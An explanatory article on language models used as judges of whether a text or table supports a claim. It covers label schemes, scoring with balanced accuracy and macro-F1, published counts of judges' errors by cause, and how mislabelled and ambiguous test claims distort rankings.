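# Language Models as Judges of Factual Support: Common Errors and Which Ones Tools or Added Knowledge Can Fix

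## What it means for a judge to find a claim supported

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently but sometimes make statements that have no basis. People can check these statements against a source, but this is slow, and *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites a cost of about a dollar per answer. Developers therefore often show another language model a statement and a text or table, and ask whether the text or table backs up the statement. A model in this role is a judge (many papers write "verifier"), the statement is the claim, and the text or table is the evidence.

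Judges get a fair number of these verdicts wrong. Some mistakes look mechanical, such as a subtraction error, and a few lines of code might fix them. Others happen because the model overlooked a detail or lacked a fact. Deciding which mistakes are worth trying to fix, and how, first requires defining a correct verdict.

### The task

A judge receives a claim and some evidence and outputs a label. Sometimes it also receives the user's question and the full answer containing the claim. These can matter, because a claim like "25 years old" can't be judged without knowing the question. Yue and colleagues always include the question. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that pools seven earlier datasets, makes the question and the full answer optional and omits both by default, because adding them to GPT-3.5's input did not raise its scores and sometimes lowered them.

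The evidence may also span several documents. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) run their judge on each document separately and count the claim as supported if any one document supports it. Li and colleagues instead join all the evidence for a claim into one text. The first method would reject a claim if one document supported only its first half and another only its second half. Tang and colleagues, however, found no need to join documents in the datasets they studied.

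### Supported is not the same as true

Yue and colleagues made some of their test cases by altering the source. In one, the question is which apostle had a thorn in his side, and the answer is Paul. The Wikipedia article on the phrase "thorn in the flesh" traces it to Paul's second letter to the Corinthians. The researchers changed "Paul" to "John" in the article and left the answer alone. The answer is still true, but the correct label is "contradicted" because the altered article contradicts it. The same article would support the claim that John had the thorn, even though that claim is false.

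So a judge has to set aside what it remembers from training wherever that conflicts with the source it is given. This is easy to forget because a related task, fact verification, is about whether a claim is true. In *From Verdict to Process* (2026), for example, a model searches for evidence and then decides whether the claim is true. Whether a claim is supported and whether it is true have the same answer only when the evidence is reliable, and Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* that claims backed by evidence can still be false.

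### Two labels or three

The simplest scheme has two labels, supported and not supported. Yue and colleagues split "not supported" into two labels, and their examples show why this might be useful.

A system asked for Germany's unemployment rate in 2020 answered 4.31% and cited a web page that gives 3.81%. The evidence conflicts with the claim, so the label is "contradicted" and the answer needs a different number. Another answer gave the highest price of a gallon of regular petrol in the United States in 2022 as $6.34, in California, and cited a news article. The passage from that article gives a national average of $4.865 and mentions ten states above $5, but has no figure for California. The $6.34 may well be right, but it needs a different source to support it, so the label is "not enough evidence", which Yue and colleagues call "extrapolatory".

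Papers use different labels. *Veri-R1* (2025), a method for training judges, uses "support", "refute" and "not enough info". *From Verdict to Process* adds a fourth label for conflicting evidence, and other datasets grade support as full, partial or absent. Li and colleagues complain that these differences made published scores impossible to compare, and they merge the labels into two. Tang and colleagues do the same because contradictions are rare in their data, and *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) also uses two labels. With only two, the German rate and the Californian price get the same label, so a judge loses no marks for failing to distinguish the two kinds of failure.

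### The "according to" test

The usual reference point for deciding whether a claim is supported is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a standard that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) wrote for human raters at Google in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A claim *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary listener would agree, with some chosen level of confidence, to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude factual truth from the standard and leave the source's trustworthiness to other measures.

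The test only works on a claim that makes sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" does not, so in a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, the rater has to read it as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released" and test that sentence instead. Rashkin and colleagues therefore split the rating into two steps. Raters first see the claim and any earlier conversation, with the source hidden, and decide whether they can tell what the claim means. Hiding the source keeps them strict, because a reader who has seen it tends to fill in what a vague sentence leaves out without noticing. They then see the source and decide whether it fully supports all of the information in the claim. The whole claim fails if any part is unsupported, or if it has misleading wording, missing context or slightly altered details.

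The standard allows inference. The source for the Harrison claim gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release in November 1968, so the reader has to work out his age from the two dates. A harder case is the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs to 558 minutes, when the source only lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films. The sum is right, but the rater has to know already that those three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues admit that such knowledge varies from person to person, and datasets differ in how much of it they allow.

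In a later version of the test, from *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a claim is still supported if a generic reader would affirm that it is true according to the document. Both versions depend on the evidence provided, which limits what any yes-or-no verdict can catch. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined conclusions that AI research tools draw from many documents at once. One report concluded that one image-generation method looked more promising than a rival based on the image generator Stable Diffusion. Human raters in a cited paper did prefer the new method, but a table in the same paper shows that it scored lower than the rival on an automatic test. The conclusion has support, but less than its wording implies. Singha Roy and colleagues graded such overstatement from 1 to 5, and at least 22% of conclusions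 scored 3 or worse for each of seven systems on each of four datasets.

### Scoring a judge

With two labels a judge can go wrong in two ways. A false acceptance is a "supported" verdict on a claim that does not deserve it. A false rejection withholds "supported" from a claim that does. Suppose people have labelled 100 claims, and a judge then labels the same ones:

| Correct label | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
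|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Not supported | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The judge was right on 84 of the 100 claims, but it accepted 12 of the 20 unsupported ones, a false acceptance rate of 60%. It rejected 4 of the 80 supported claims, a false rejection rate of 5%.

Tang and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones. Here the judge is right on 95% of the supported claims and 40% of the rest, so its balanced accuracy is 67.5%. A judge that accepts every claim gets 50%, whatever the mix of claims.

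Macro-F1 takes a little more work. The F1 score for one label is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

where a hit is a correct use of the label, a false alarm is a wrong use of it, and a miss is a case that should have received it and did not. For "supported" this gives 152 / (152 + 12 + 4), or 0.90. For "not supported" it gives 16 / (16 + 4 + 12), or 0.50. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.70. Unlike balanced accuracy it shifts with the mix of claims: on a set with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, the same two error rates would give 0.65. Scores from differently mixed datasets therefore do not line up, even for one unchanged judge.

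Raw accuracy can mislead. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of factuality benchmarks from Google, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested candidate judges on 320 human-rated responses. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the older of two prompts, had the highest accuracy, 80.9%, but its F1 on the unsupported responses was only 24.7%. Their figures work out to 10 of the 68 unsupported responses caught, and a judge that accepted every response would have been 78.8% accurate. Cheng and colleagues used macro-F1 instead and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. GPT-5 was only 71.6% accurate, but it caught 46 of the 68. It also wrongly rejected 69 of the 252 supported responses, and whether that is a good trade depends on what the verdicts are for.

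Error rates in published tables are easy to misread because they do not always use the same denominator. Li and colleagues report false acceptances as a share of all claims. On a set of questions from domain experts, their figure for GPT-4 without chain of thought (reasoning that a model writes out before its verdict) is 32.8%. Half the claims in that set are unsupported, so GPT-4 accepted about two thirds of them.

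### Three kinds of judge

Entailment models are the oldest kind. Researchers train them on pairs of texts, a premise and a hypothesis, to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. When the premise is the evidence and the hypothesis is the claim, these three outputs match the three labels above. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes AutoAIS, a metric that replaces human AIS raters with such a model, and cites earlier studies in which the metric agreed closely with the raters. Other results are mixed. In tests by Tang and colleagues, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had a balanced accuracy of 61.0%, against 75.3% for GPT-4. But on three datasets that Li and colleagues held back from training, another entailment model of that size averaged a macro-F1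 of 80.5, slightly above the 78.9 of GPT-4 with chain of thought. Si and colleagues think such models struggle with fine-grained errors and with the variety of ways a claim can be wrong.

A prompted language model needs no special training. The operator writes an instruction that defines the labels, adds the claim and the evidence, and reads the verdict. This is the easiest kind of judge to experiment with, because the operator can change the label definitions or add a few worked examples by editing the prompt. The drawback is cost, which was $107 in 2024 for running GPT-4 on the roughly 13,000 claims in the benchmark of Tang and colleagues.

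Small fine-tuned judges are meant to match this quality at lower cost. Tang and colleagues trained one, MiniCheck, on data written by GPT-4. They split a claim into atomic facts, and for each fact GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only in combination. GPT-4 then combined all the sentences into a document. Leaving out one sentence and rewriting the document produced a nearly identical text that no longer supports the claim, so MiniCheck had to learn to check every part of the claim. With 770 million parameters, it reached 74.7% balanced accuracy, within a point of GPT-4, and judging the same 13,000 claims cost 24 cents.

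The comparison has held up against newer models. Si and colleagues trained FaithLens, a judge with 8 billion parameters that also explains each verdict. Its macro-F1 averaged 86.4 over twelve datasets, against 86.1 for GPT-5.2, 82.1 for OpenAI's o3 and 80.7 for a larger MiniCheck model. The 0.3-point gap between FaithLens and GPT-5.2 is small enough to treat as a tie, but running 1,200 examples cost 10 cents with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

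### Where the verdicts go

Some benchmarks use judges' verdicts to score models. In the part of FACTS that tests whether models stick to a document, a response counts as accurate only if every claim in it is supported or needs no support, and the response also answers the request. Cheng and colleagues average the scores of two judge models from different companies because models tend to favour their own output.

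Judges also check citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) pairs each statement in an AI-written report with the web page it cites, fetches the page and has a judge decide "support" or "not support". In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) separately check whether the link opens, whether the page is on the topic, and whether it supports the claim. For the leading models in their comparison, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were relevant, but the judge found support for only 39% to 77% of claims. The judge could have wrongly rejected some of the others. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by checking only 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

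Verdicts also serve as rewards in training, which reinforces the answers that score well. Seo and colleagues point out that speed and price matter greatly here because training needs verdicts on a huge number of answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets out a formula that rewards the share of claims the judge finds supported. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a binary reward instead. The judge compares the whole answer with retrieved documents, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. In their experiments, this cut the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3% and did better than a reward based on the share of supported claims.

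The blunt rule of Chen and colleagues groups "not enough evidence" with "supported", while the share-based formula groups it with "contradicted". If an answer has ten claims, eight of them supported and two that the documents never mention, the share-based formula gives it 0.8 and the blunt rule gives it 1. If nine claims are supported and one is contradicted, the rewards are 0.9 and 0. A judge that tends to mistake missing evidence for contradiction would lose no marks for this on a two-label benchmark, but it would do real damage if used to compute the blunt rule's reward, since one such mistake would cut the first answer's reward from 1 to 0.

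## Counting a judge's errors by cause

An operator can't tell from a macro-F1 of 0.70 whether the judge makes arithmetic errors, misunderstands the labels or overlooks evidence, and each of these needs a different fix. The usual way to find out is to read a sample of the judge's mistakes and sort them by cause. Several research groups have published such counts. Their results differ widely, partly because judges fail in different ways, but a good deal of the difference comes from how the researchers chose and sorted the errors.

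### How to do the count

The operator runs the judge on claims that people have already labelled and has it write out its reasoning before each verdict. Each disagreement between the verdict and the human label is a candidate error. Some disagreements come from mistakes in the human label or from claims that could reasonably go either way, and the operator has to set these aside. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), for example, sorts its sampled errors into genuine model errors, annotation mistakes and debatable cases.

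When there are too many errors to read, an operator can read a sample, but how the sample is drawn affects the result. Li and colleagues took 25 false acceptances and 25 false rejections from each of their four larger datasets. One of these, HAGRID, pairs GPT-3.5's answers with Wikipedia passages. On it, their GPT-3.5 judge made about four false acceptances for every false rejection, so an even split gives false rejections more than twice their real weight. The operator can easily correct this by counting the causes of false acceptances and false rejections separately, then scaling each count to the total number of errors of that type.

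The coder then compares the judge's reasoning with the evidence, looks for the step that went wrong, and writes down one main cause. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) check six steps: whether the judge picked the right passages, understood them, drew a sound inference, judged the strength of the evidence reasonably, gave a verdict that matches its own reasoning, and used only information from the evidence.

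Assigning one cause to each error makes the percentages add up to 100, but broad causes can be useless for choosing a remedy. *R2VC* (2026) proposes a broad label plus a narrower one. For example, it divides "insufficient or ambiguous evidence" into claims that require a definition and claims on which the sources conflict. An operator can add a missing definition to the prompt, but that doesn't resolve a conflict between sources.

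The coder also needs rules for errors that fit two categories. In a case from Yue and colleagues, the claim put the average salary of an Amazon software engineer at $131,930, and the cited page gave $132,147. GPT-4 accepted the claim because the figures were "very close". Yue and colleagues classify this error under symbolic operators, since GPT-4 treated "approximately equal" as "equal". But their category for failures to compare fine-grained information would fit just as well, since they define such information to include numerical values.

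For this reason a second person should code at least part of the sample without seeing the first person's codes. Raw agreement between the two can look better than it is when one category dominates. Suppose the true shares are 66%, 16%, 11% and 7%, roughly what Li and colleagues found. Two coders who assigned categories blindly in those proportions would still agree on 48% of the errors. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

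κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 80% observed agreement, kappa is (0.80 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or about 0.62.

Agreement can be poor even on questions simpler than why a judge went wrong. Seo and colleagues had two people read each of 344 disputed cases, at about four minutes a case, and decide whether the judge's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable. Agreement was 52.4% in the first round, and they needed a second round to separate slips from real differences of opinion. Huang and colleagues used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to code 1,686 pieces of reasoning. They checked 60 by hand and report an agreement of 0.8.

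### Four published counts

Yue and colleagues read all the errors that GPT-4 made when given no worked examples. They do not give the total, but it was probably 36, because GPT-4 was right on 85.1% of their 242 answers from the Bing search engine, and the percentages they report for three causes match 11, 8 and 5 errors out of 36. The remaining 12 errors are the largest group, though they have no row of their own in the results. Yue and colleagues say that in most of these, GPT-4 overlooked the context and did not base its verdict on the source.

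Li and colleagues coded 321 errors that GPT-3.5 made with chain of thought on seven datasets. Their main category, insensitivity to fine-grained information, is very broad and includes many bad inferences as well as overlooked details. In one such inference, GPT-3.5 accepted the claim that a party leader became a traitor, based on evidence that he "fell out of favor with the regime". GPT-3.5 missed a detail of the claim in 43% of its false acceptances and made an unwarranted connection in 41%. In its false rejections, it missed or misread a detail of the evidence 46% of the time and failed to make a necessary inference or summary 39% of the time.

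Seo and colleagues coded 68 errors made by o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. The claims came from 14 datasets, including medical, legal and financial material as well as news summaries.

The fourth count covers a much smaller judge. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on reasoning written by GPT-4o-mini, then compared its errors on general claims, scientific claims, and claims derived from school-level mathematics problems.

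| Count | Judge | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | GPT-4 | Ignored context, about 33%; fine-grained information, 30.6%; misread task or labels, 22.2%; symbolic operators, 13.9% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Fine-grained information, 66.0%; missing information or ambiguous reference, 15.6%; doubtful human label, 11.2%; everything else, 7.2% |
| Seo and colleagues | Four models from 2024 and 2025 | Missed detail of the claim, 47.1%; misread evidence, 36.8%; over-generalisation, 8.8%; numerical error, 7.3% |
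| Rao and Callison-Burch, general claims | 1B model | Shared wording mistaken for support, 5.3%; failure to combine sentences, 4.6% (shares of all claims, not of errors) |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, scientific claims | 1B model | Overcaution, 41.4%; negation or time, 32.8% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, mathematical claims | 1B model | Arithmetic, 43.2%; overcaution, 25.0%; failure to combine sentences, 22.7% |

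In the counts on larger models, most errors involve careless reading or bad inference, and arithmetic is a minor cause. An operator should not take this as a general rule, because the small judge's main fault on school mathematics was arithmetic. In one case, it rejected the claim that a market seller earns $18 a day, although the document had all the numbers needed to calculate this. On scientific claims, it was instead too strict. It rejected a true claim about the 1,000 Genomes project because the document did not mention the number of genomes.

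Rao and Callison-Burch also examined nine widely used datasets and found that most claims only require a judge to find a matching passage, while few require calculation. Seo and colleagues counted errors on many of the same datasets, so their 7% share of numerical errors is partly due to how few of those claims involve arithmetic. The share would probably be higher for a judge that checks company accounts.

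### The errors that looked easy to fix

The last 7.2% of the errors that Li and colleagues counted, about 23, came from trouble with numerical and symbolic operations, misreading of the task or the labels, and missing commonsense knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that these "can be more easily fixed" than the rest with external tools, necessary knowledge supplied in the prompt, and clearer instructions with worked examples. This is a reasonable guess, since a calculator does not make subtraction errors and a sentence of background is easy to add, but they did not test it. Earlier in the paper they tried several prompts, with little gain, but they measured only the overall results and not the effect on these errors.

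GPT-3.5, their judge, was wrong on about 26% of claims, averaged over the seven datasets. Even if the guess is right, removing 7.2% of those errors would have raised its accuracy by only about two percentage points.

The same calculation gives a better result for GPT-4 in the earlier count. Misread labels and symbolic operators account for 13 of what were probably 36 errors, so fixing all 13 would have raised accuracy from 85% to about 90%. The difference between the models may come partly from the labels, since GPT-3.5 had only two to choose from, and so fewer distinctions to misread, while GPT-4 had three.

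The 7.2% figure also seems too low. Li and colleagues count overlooked figures and dates as fine-grained information, so the 66% probably includes some errors that code could catch. They also seem to have misclassified one of their own examples. The claim is that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002. According to the evidence, by 2026 Ireland will not have played in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". Since 2026 minus 24 is 2002, the human label of "supported" was right. GPT-3.5 rejected the claim because it wrongly gave 1994 as the start of Ireland's absence, and one line of code could have done the subtraction correctly. Li and colleagues file the case under doubtful human labels, on the grounds that nobody could reach "supported" from the evidence.

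One example does not show how many other errors are misfiled, but the "easy" group has only about 23, so ten more would increase it by almost half.

### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

These counts cannot meaningfully be added into one breakdown of more than 400 errors, most obviously because their categories do not match. Yue and colleagues have a category for misread labels that Seo and colleagues lack. The "fine-grained information" category in the count by Li and colleagues includes bad inferences, which Seo and colleagues would probably split between "misread evidence" and "over-generalisation". Seo and colleagues counted no errors from missing background knowledge among their 68, because they treated cases that depended on outside knowledge, such as knowing that H2O is water, as ambiguous and removed them before counting.

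The samples differ as well. Seo and colleagues began with 1,749 claims, and on about 40% of these at least one of their four models disagreed with the human label. They then had GPT-4o-mini check the reasoning behind each of these verdicts for completeness, for logical coherence and for whether each step was justified. Human readers saw only the 344 cases that passed all three checks, and the 68 errors come from these. They did not see roughly 350 other disagreements in which GPT-4o-mini had found something wrong with the reasoning. The 68 errors therefore all had reasoning plausible enough to pass the checks, and a judge's ordinary errors may have a different mix of causes. GPT-4o-mini would probably have rejected a case with a glaring arithmetic mistake, for example.

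The mix of causes also depends on the judge. When Yue and colleagues repeated their analysis with ChatGPT, a weaker model, they attributed 79.4% of its errors to ignored context, compared with about a third for GPT-4. They attributed another 13.8% to fine-grained information, 6.8% to symbolic operations, and none to misread labels. ChatGPT probably ignored the source so often that subtler problems had little chance to show, since it is unlikely to have understood the labels better than GPT-4 did.

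Newer models also differ from each other. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) compares three on the same scientific claims. Mistral labelled 57 contradicted claims as supported, compared with 32 for Llama 3.1 and 2 for Qwen3. These figures count errors by direction, not by cause, but averaging them would hide how much the models differ.

The error counts are also small. Five of GPT-4's 36 errors (13.9%) involved symbolic operators, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 29%. Five of the 68 errors (7.3%) were numerical, with an interval of about 3% to 16%. The difference between the two shares could easily be due to chance.

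### Reading a cause off the written reasoning

All of these counts assume that the judge's written reasoning shows why it reached its verdict. Often the coder is guessing. Yue and colleagues print three examples of ChatGPT's errors, one for each cause they identified:

- A page about Heinz in the 1870s does not mention ketchup as a remedy in the 1830s, but ChatGPT wrote that the page supports this. They call it overlooked context.
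- A page gives Norway's coastline as 2,650 km, or over 25,000 km with fjords and islands. ChatGPT wrote that it gives 100,915 km, the figure in the claim. They call it fine-grained information.
- A paper's author list does not include the computer scientist Andrew Ng. ChatGPT wrote that the list clearly names him. They call it a failed symbolic operation, because the task was to check whether a name belongs to a set.

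In all three cases, ChatGPT attributed something in the claim to the source. Nothing in its reasoning points to three different causes. The categories seem to reflect the type of claim, and they could mislead an operator. Code that checks names against a list might help with the third case, but making the judge quote the source before deciding might also help, and would cover the other two.

Reasoning can also contain a mistake that doesn't affect the verdict. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, their small judge compared a claim that water boils at 100°C with a document that gives 212°F. It wrote that 100°C is equivalent to 100°F, then that 100°C equals 212°F, and correctly accepted the claim. If the verdict had been wrong, a coder would surely have blamed the false conversion.

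Huang and colleagues found a similar mismatch on a larger scale when they tested six judges on medical answers in which clinicians had marked the errors. Mistral Small 3 caught the most errors, 34.9%, even though it had the worst reasoning, with only 64% of its traces free of faults. GPT-5.4 had the best reasoning, at 89%, but caught 25.6% of the errors. Huang and colleagues attribute Mistral's result mostly to lucky guesses. An operator who repaired every visible fault in the reasoning might therefore not see the verdicts improve. The counted causes are best treated as hypotheses, which the operator can test by changing one thing at a time and running the judge again.

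### Counts on newer judges

The four counts above mostly cover models that are now old or very small. Two counts from September 2026 include newer models, but neither count has a separate category for arithmetic.

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 errors, 30 from each of five judges: o4-mini, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller Qwen models. The claims came straight from scientific papers, so all of them were supported. In 83 cases (55.3%), the judge had the right passage and recognised the substance of the claim, but withheld full support because some detail, such as an exact count or a pointer to an appendix, did not appear word for word. In 54 cases (36.0%), the retrieval system had not found the right passage, and in 13 (8.7%), the judge's output was unreadable.

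The excessive strictness resembles what Rao and Callison-Burch saw in their 1B judge on scientific claims, so it is not just a weakness of tiny models. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues say these judges are stricter than the label definition intends, and they suggest adjusting the rubric or the judge's calibration. They did not test this remedy either, but if it works, clearer instructions could remove a far larger share of errors than the 7.2% in the older count, which bears on the guess about easy errors. A more lenient rubric might also lead judges to accept unsupported claims, and this set cannot reveal such errors because it contains no unsupported claims.

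The pooled shares again hide differences between judges. When Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues gave the judges the correct paragraph directly, o4-mini's error rate fell from 9.6% to 1.2%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell only from 15.6% to 14.0%. Better retrieval would therefore help o4-mini a lot but Claude Haiku 4.5 very little.

Huang and colleagues count faults in all of a judge's reasoning traces, including those that led to correct verdicts, so their percentages are not shares of wrong verdicts. Mistral Small 3, the oldest of the three judges compared here, ignored relevant passages in 20.6% of its traces and failed to understand passages in 16%. Qwen3.6-27B's main faults were inferences that went beyond the evidence (12.8%) and selective use of the evidence (12.5%). GPT-5.4 went beyond the evidence in 6.4% of its traces and was overconfident in 2.8%. In this comparison, the better judges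 ignored or misunderstood passages less often, and faulty inference made up a larger share of their remaining faults. These results come from one medical dataset, and a model did nearly all of the labeling of faults.

When a judge depends on a search system, some of its errors can be counted by cause without reading its reasoning. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses claims whose correct evidence is known and checks at which stage that evidence went missing. When the system searched a selected set of documents, it made 62 errors, and in 56 of them the judge had all the evidence and still gave the wrong verdict. When it searched the full collections, it made 90 errors, but the judge had all the evidence in only 20 of them. In 65 of the others, the evidence was not in the collection or the search failed to find it.

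## Ruling out wrong labels, ambiguous claims and withheld evidence

A disagreement between the judge and a human label is the judge's error only if the label is right, the claim has one reasonable reading, and the judge was given the evidence behind the label. An operator needs to check these conditions before trying any remedy, because the same labels will be used to measure whether the remedy worked. For example, if a label wrongly marks a claim as unsupported, a stricter prompt that makes the judge reject the claim would raise its score even though the new verdict is wrong.

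### Re-checking the labels

Before any judging began, Seo and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 405B each claim from their 14 datasets without its document and asked whether a researcher could check it as written. This removed about 42% of the claims, including "Employees have 52 days to accept", which doesn't identify the employees or the offer. A word-overlap test removed another 3% that nearly copied the document. They then balanced the labels, which left 1,749 claims.

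Their four models then judged every claim, and GPT-4o-mini ran its three checks on the reasoning behind the roughly 700 disagreements with the human labels. If the reasoning failed any check, the human label stayed. People then read the 344 cases that passed all three.

Two people read the model's reasoning in each case, with three possible outcomes:

- Both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, so the label was wrong (117 cases).
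- Both found the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable, so the model was wrong (68 cases).
- Any other combination made the case ambiguous (159 cases).

Seo and colleagues corrected the 117 labels and removed the 159 ambiguous claims. The remaining 1,590 claims make up a dataset called ClearFacts, and the ambiguous ones make up GrayFacts.

Of the 344 cases, 276 were not model errors. Those 276 cases still make up about 39% of all 700 or so disagreements.

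The wrong labels mostly made correct models look too lenient. The cleaning raised the number of supported claims from 872 to 897 and cut unsupported ones from 869 to 693. These totals imply that at least about 70 of the 117 wrong labels had marked a supported claim as unsupported. The change was largest in a set of CNN news summaries, where unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21 and supported ones rose from 47 to 62.

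Other datasets have the opposite problem. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), a language model flagged possible errors in summaries from an existing dataset, and people reviewed what it flagged. Of 500 summaries labeled "consistent", 128 contained errors. An operator therefore has to check samples with each label.

Mislabelled and ambiguous claims together make up about 16% of the 1,749 claims, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original datasets. They had already filtered out many vague claims and changed the balance of labels. They also read only a fifth of the claims, so some wrong labels probably remain. For example, nobody rechecked a claim if all four models made the same mistake as the annotator.

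### What the cleaning did to the rankings

Seo and colleagues compared nine judges before and after the cleaning, without giving any of them worked examples. The table gives macro-F1 for seven of them, with each one's rank among the nine in brackets. "R1" marks open models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model.

| Judge | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
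| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck, 7B version | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6) | 81.2 (6) | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

Every score rose, but o1 gained 12.7 points and MiniCheck only 7.8. MiniCheck fell from second place, 0.7 points ahead of o1, to fifth, 4.2 points behind o1 and tied with Qwen2.5 32B. An operator choosing between the two based on the original labels would have picked MiniCheck, the weaker model.

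o1 scored surprisingly low on GrayFacts, below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Seo and colleagues suspect this is because the source datasets label ambiguous cases differently. A bigger reason is probably how the team built GrayFacts. They included a claim only if one of four leading models had disagreed with its label, so any model that reasons like those four was bound to score badly. o1 accepted about 85% of the GrayFacts claims, while MiniCheck accepted 56%.

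The same selection may have biased ClearFacts against MiniCheck. Seo and colleagues checked a label for errors when one of their four models disagreed with it, but never when only MiniCheck did. They left the four models out of the ranking to avoid bias, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them, o3-mini and GPT-4o. MiniCheck's exact rank is therefore uncertain. It is much clearer that a 0.7-point lead means nothing when about 16% of the claims have wrong or debatable labels.

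### Four kinds of ambiguity

Seo and colleagues sorted the GrayFacts claims by the main source of doubt:

- **Contextual (37.7%).** The document leaves something out or only hints at it. An article about a fashion photographer calls him "Richardson", and the claim is about Terry Richardson.
- **Linguistic (29.6%).** The wording has more than one reasonable reading. The betting company Paddy Power deleted a tweet, and a spokesperson said it was a joke and "no offense was meant". The claim is that the company apologised.
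- **Knowledge (20.1%).** The verdict depends on a fact that some readers lack. A document lists the consonants of the Araona language in phonetic symbols, and the claim is that they include the Spanish ñ. The reader has to know which symbol stands for that sound.
- **Numerical (10.1%).** The verdict depends on how much rounding is acceptable. A document gives the average weight of American men as 197.9 pounds, and the claim says "around 198".

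The other 2.5% fit none of these. The weight example hardly seems ambiguous, since "around" easily covers a tenth of a pound. The label was probably wrong.

Models also disagree more on these claims. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts.

Removing ambiguous claims makes a test cleaner, but they will still come up when the judge is in use. An operator can settle many of them in advance by deciding how much rounding to allow, whether a surname is enough to identify someone, and what background knowledge the judge may use. The operator must then relabel the test claims to match. Rules like these don't settle whether Paddy Power apologised, so claims like that are better scored separately or left out.

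### How far people agree

Some labels are wrong because an annotator misread the evidence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with annotators trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the TREC evaluations of search systems. Both graded whether a cited passage supported a sentence fully, partially or not at all, and they agreed on 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs.

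On another 4,165 pairs, the annotators saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The two sets cover different topics, but some of the rise probably came from annotators deferring to GPT-4o. Labels produced this way make a judge look better than it is, so annotators should choose their labels before seeing the judge's.

Thakur and colleagues then had an independent person re-judge 537 of the disagreements without seeing either label. On the pairs that annotators had labelled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the annotator 31% and with neither 18%. This is only one person's opinion, but some of the annotators' mistakes are clear. One passage gives the ages of Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas as 19 and 19, yet an annotator found no support for the claim that both were 19. Annotators often missed statements in the middle or at the end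 of a passage, and they occasionally accepted a claim that the passage did not support, perhaps from memory. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of the sentence it was checking, or judged the sentence partially supported because the passage was on a similar theme.

Agreement can be much higher than this. For *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), two annotators sorted 250 scientific claims and their evidence into five categories without seeing any model's output or the original labels. They agreed on 94.4%, with a kappa of 0.73. Agreement was 86.1% in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), where the evidence was segments of recordings. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators checked automatic support labels and agreed with 79.7% and 75.1% of them.

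Since the tasks differ so much, operators have to measure human agreement on their own claims. That agreement rate is roughly the highest score the judge can reach. If two careful people agree on 86% of claims, a judge that matches one of them 86% of the time is doing as well as a second person would, and most of its remaining "errors" may be differences of opinion.

Richer evidence does not always reduce disagreement between annotators. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had the same annotators judge statements against an image and against its caption. With the image, disagreement was lower for some statements and higher for others, with no clear overall drop.

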